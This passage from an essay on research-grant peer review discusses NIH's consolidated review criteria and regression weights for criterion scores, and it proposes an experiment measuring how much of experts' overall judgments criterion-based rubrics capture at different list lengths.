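| Investigators | 0.048 | Expertise and resources | 0.021 |
| Environment | 0.009 | (included in expertise and resources) | – |

Importance gained influence on the overall score and approach lost some, though rigour and feasibility still had a larger coefficient than importance. Merging the criteria may have caused this shift, but so may NIH's new guidance, which told reviewers for the first time how to weigh the criteria. NIH's *Reviewer Guide* calls importance "the primary driver of overall impact", and under the new guidance the importance score limits how good the overall score can be.

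The limit makes the criteria interact, since excellent methods can't rescue an unimportant project. Reviewers may have judged this way before. In an earlier talk also called *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, Reed (2026) showed a regression of overall scores on criterion scores for more than 123,000 applications from 2010 to 2013. On NIH's scale, where low scores are better, the coefficients were 7.6 for approach, 3.4 for significance and −0.8 for their interaction, which means that approach counted for less when significance was poor. The coefficient for environment was only −0.2, so dropping its score would have lost little information about the overall score.

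Neither talk gives an R² for the regressions, so they don't show whether the three factors preserve more or less of reviewers' overall judgments than the five criteria did. NIH still plans to evaluate the change, but outsiders may find it harder to do so. NIH proposed in 2026 to stop releasing overall impact scores to applicants while continuing to release the scores for each factor, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies.

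### How to measure the loss at different list lengths

None of these studies measures how much of a holistic judgment the sub-scores miss as the number of criteria changes. A direct test could use 240 memos on the grocery question. Experts would give each memo an overall score, score it on a list of criteria a month later, and give it a new overall score a month after that. Comparing the two overall scores would show how stable the experts' opinions are.

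The researchers would randomly assign each expert one of three lists: 12 narrow criteria, only 3 of those 12, or 3 broad criteria that together cover all 12. For each list, they would fit a weighted sum and a formula with interactions to some of the memos, then test how well each formula predicts the experts' stable opinions of the rest. By Dawes's estimate of 15 to 20 cases per variable, 240 memos are enough to fit weights for 12 criteria, but estimating all 66 pairwise interactions would take many more. At the speed of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, each expert would need about 19 hours to score the memos with a rubric.

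The researchers could also take the scores from experts who used all 12 criteria, delete the scores for nine of the criteria, and compare the rest with scores from experts who saw only the remaining three. This would separate the two effects of a shorter list. Deleting the scores would show what information is lost without the nine criteria, and comparing the two groups would show whether a lighter workload improved the scoring.

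If Zou and Xu are right, even the formula with interactions should miss much of the experts' stable opinion, whichever of the three lists it uses, and the three broad criteria should do no better than the 12 narrow ones. Their claim is about creative work, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with editors and short stories.
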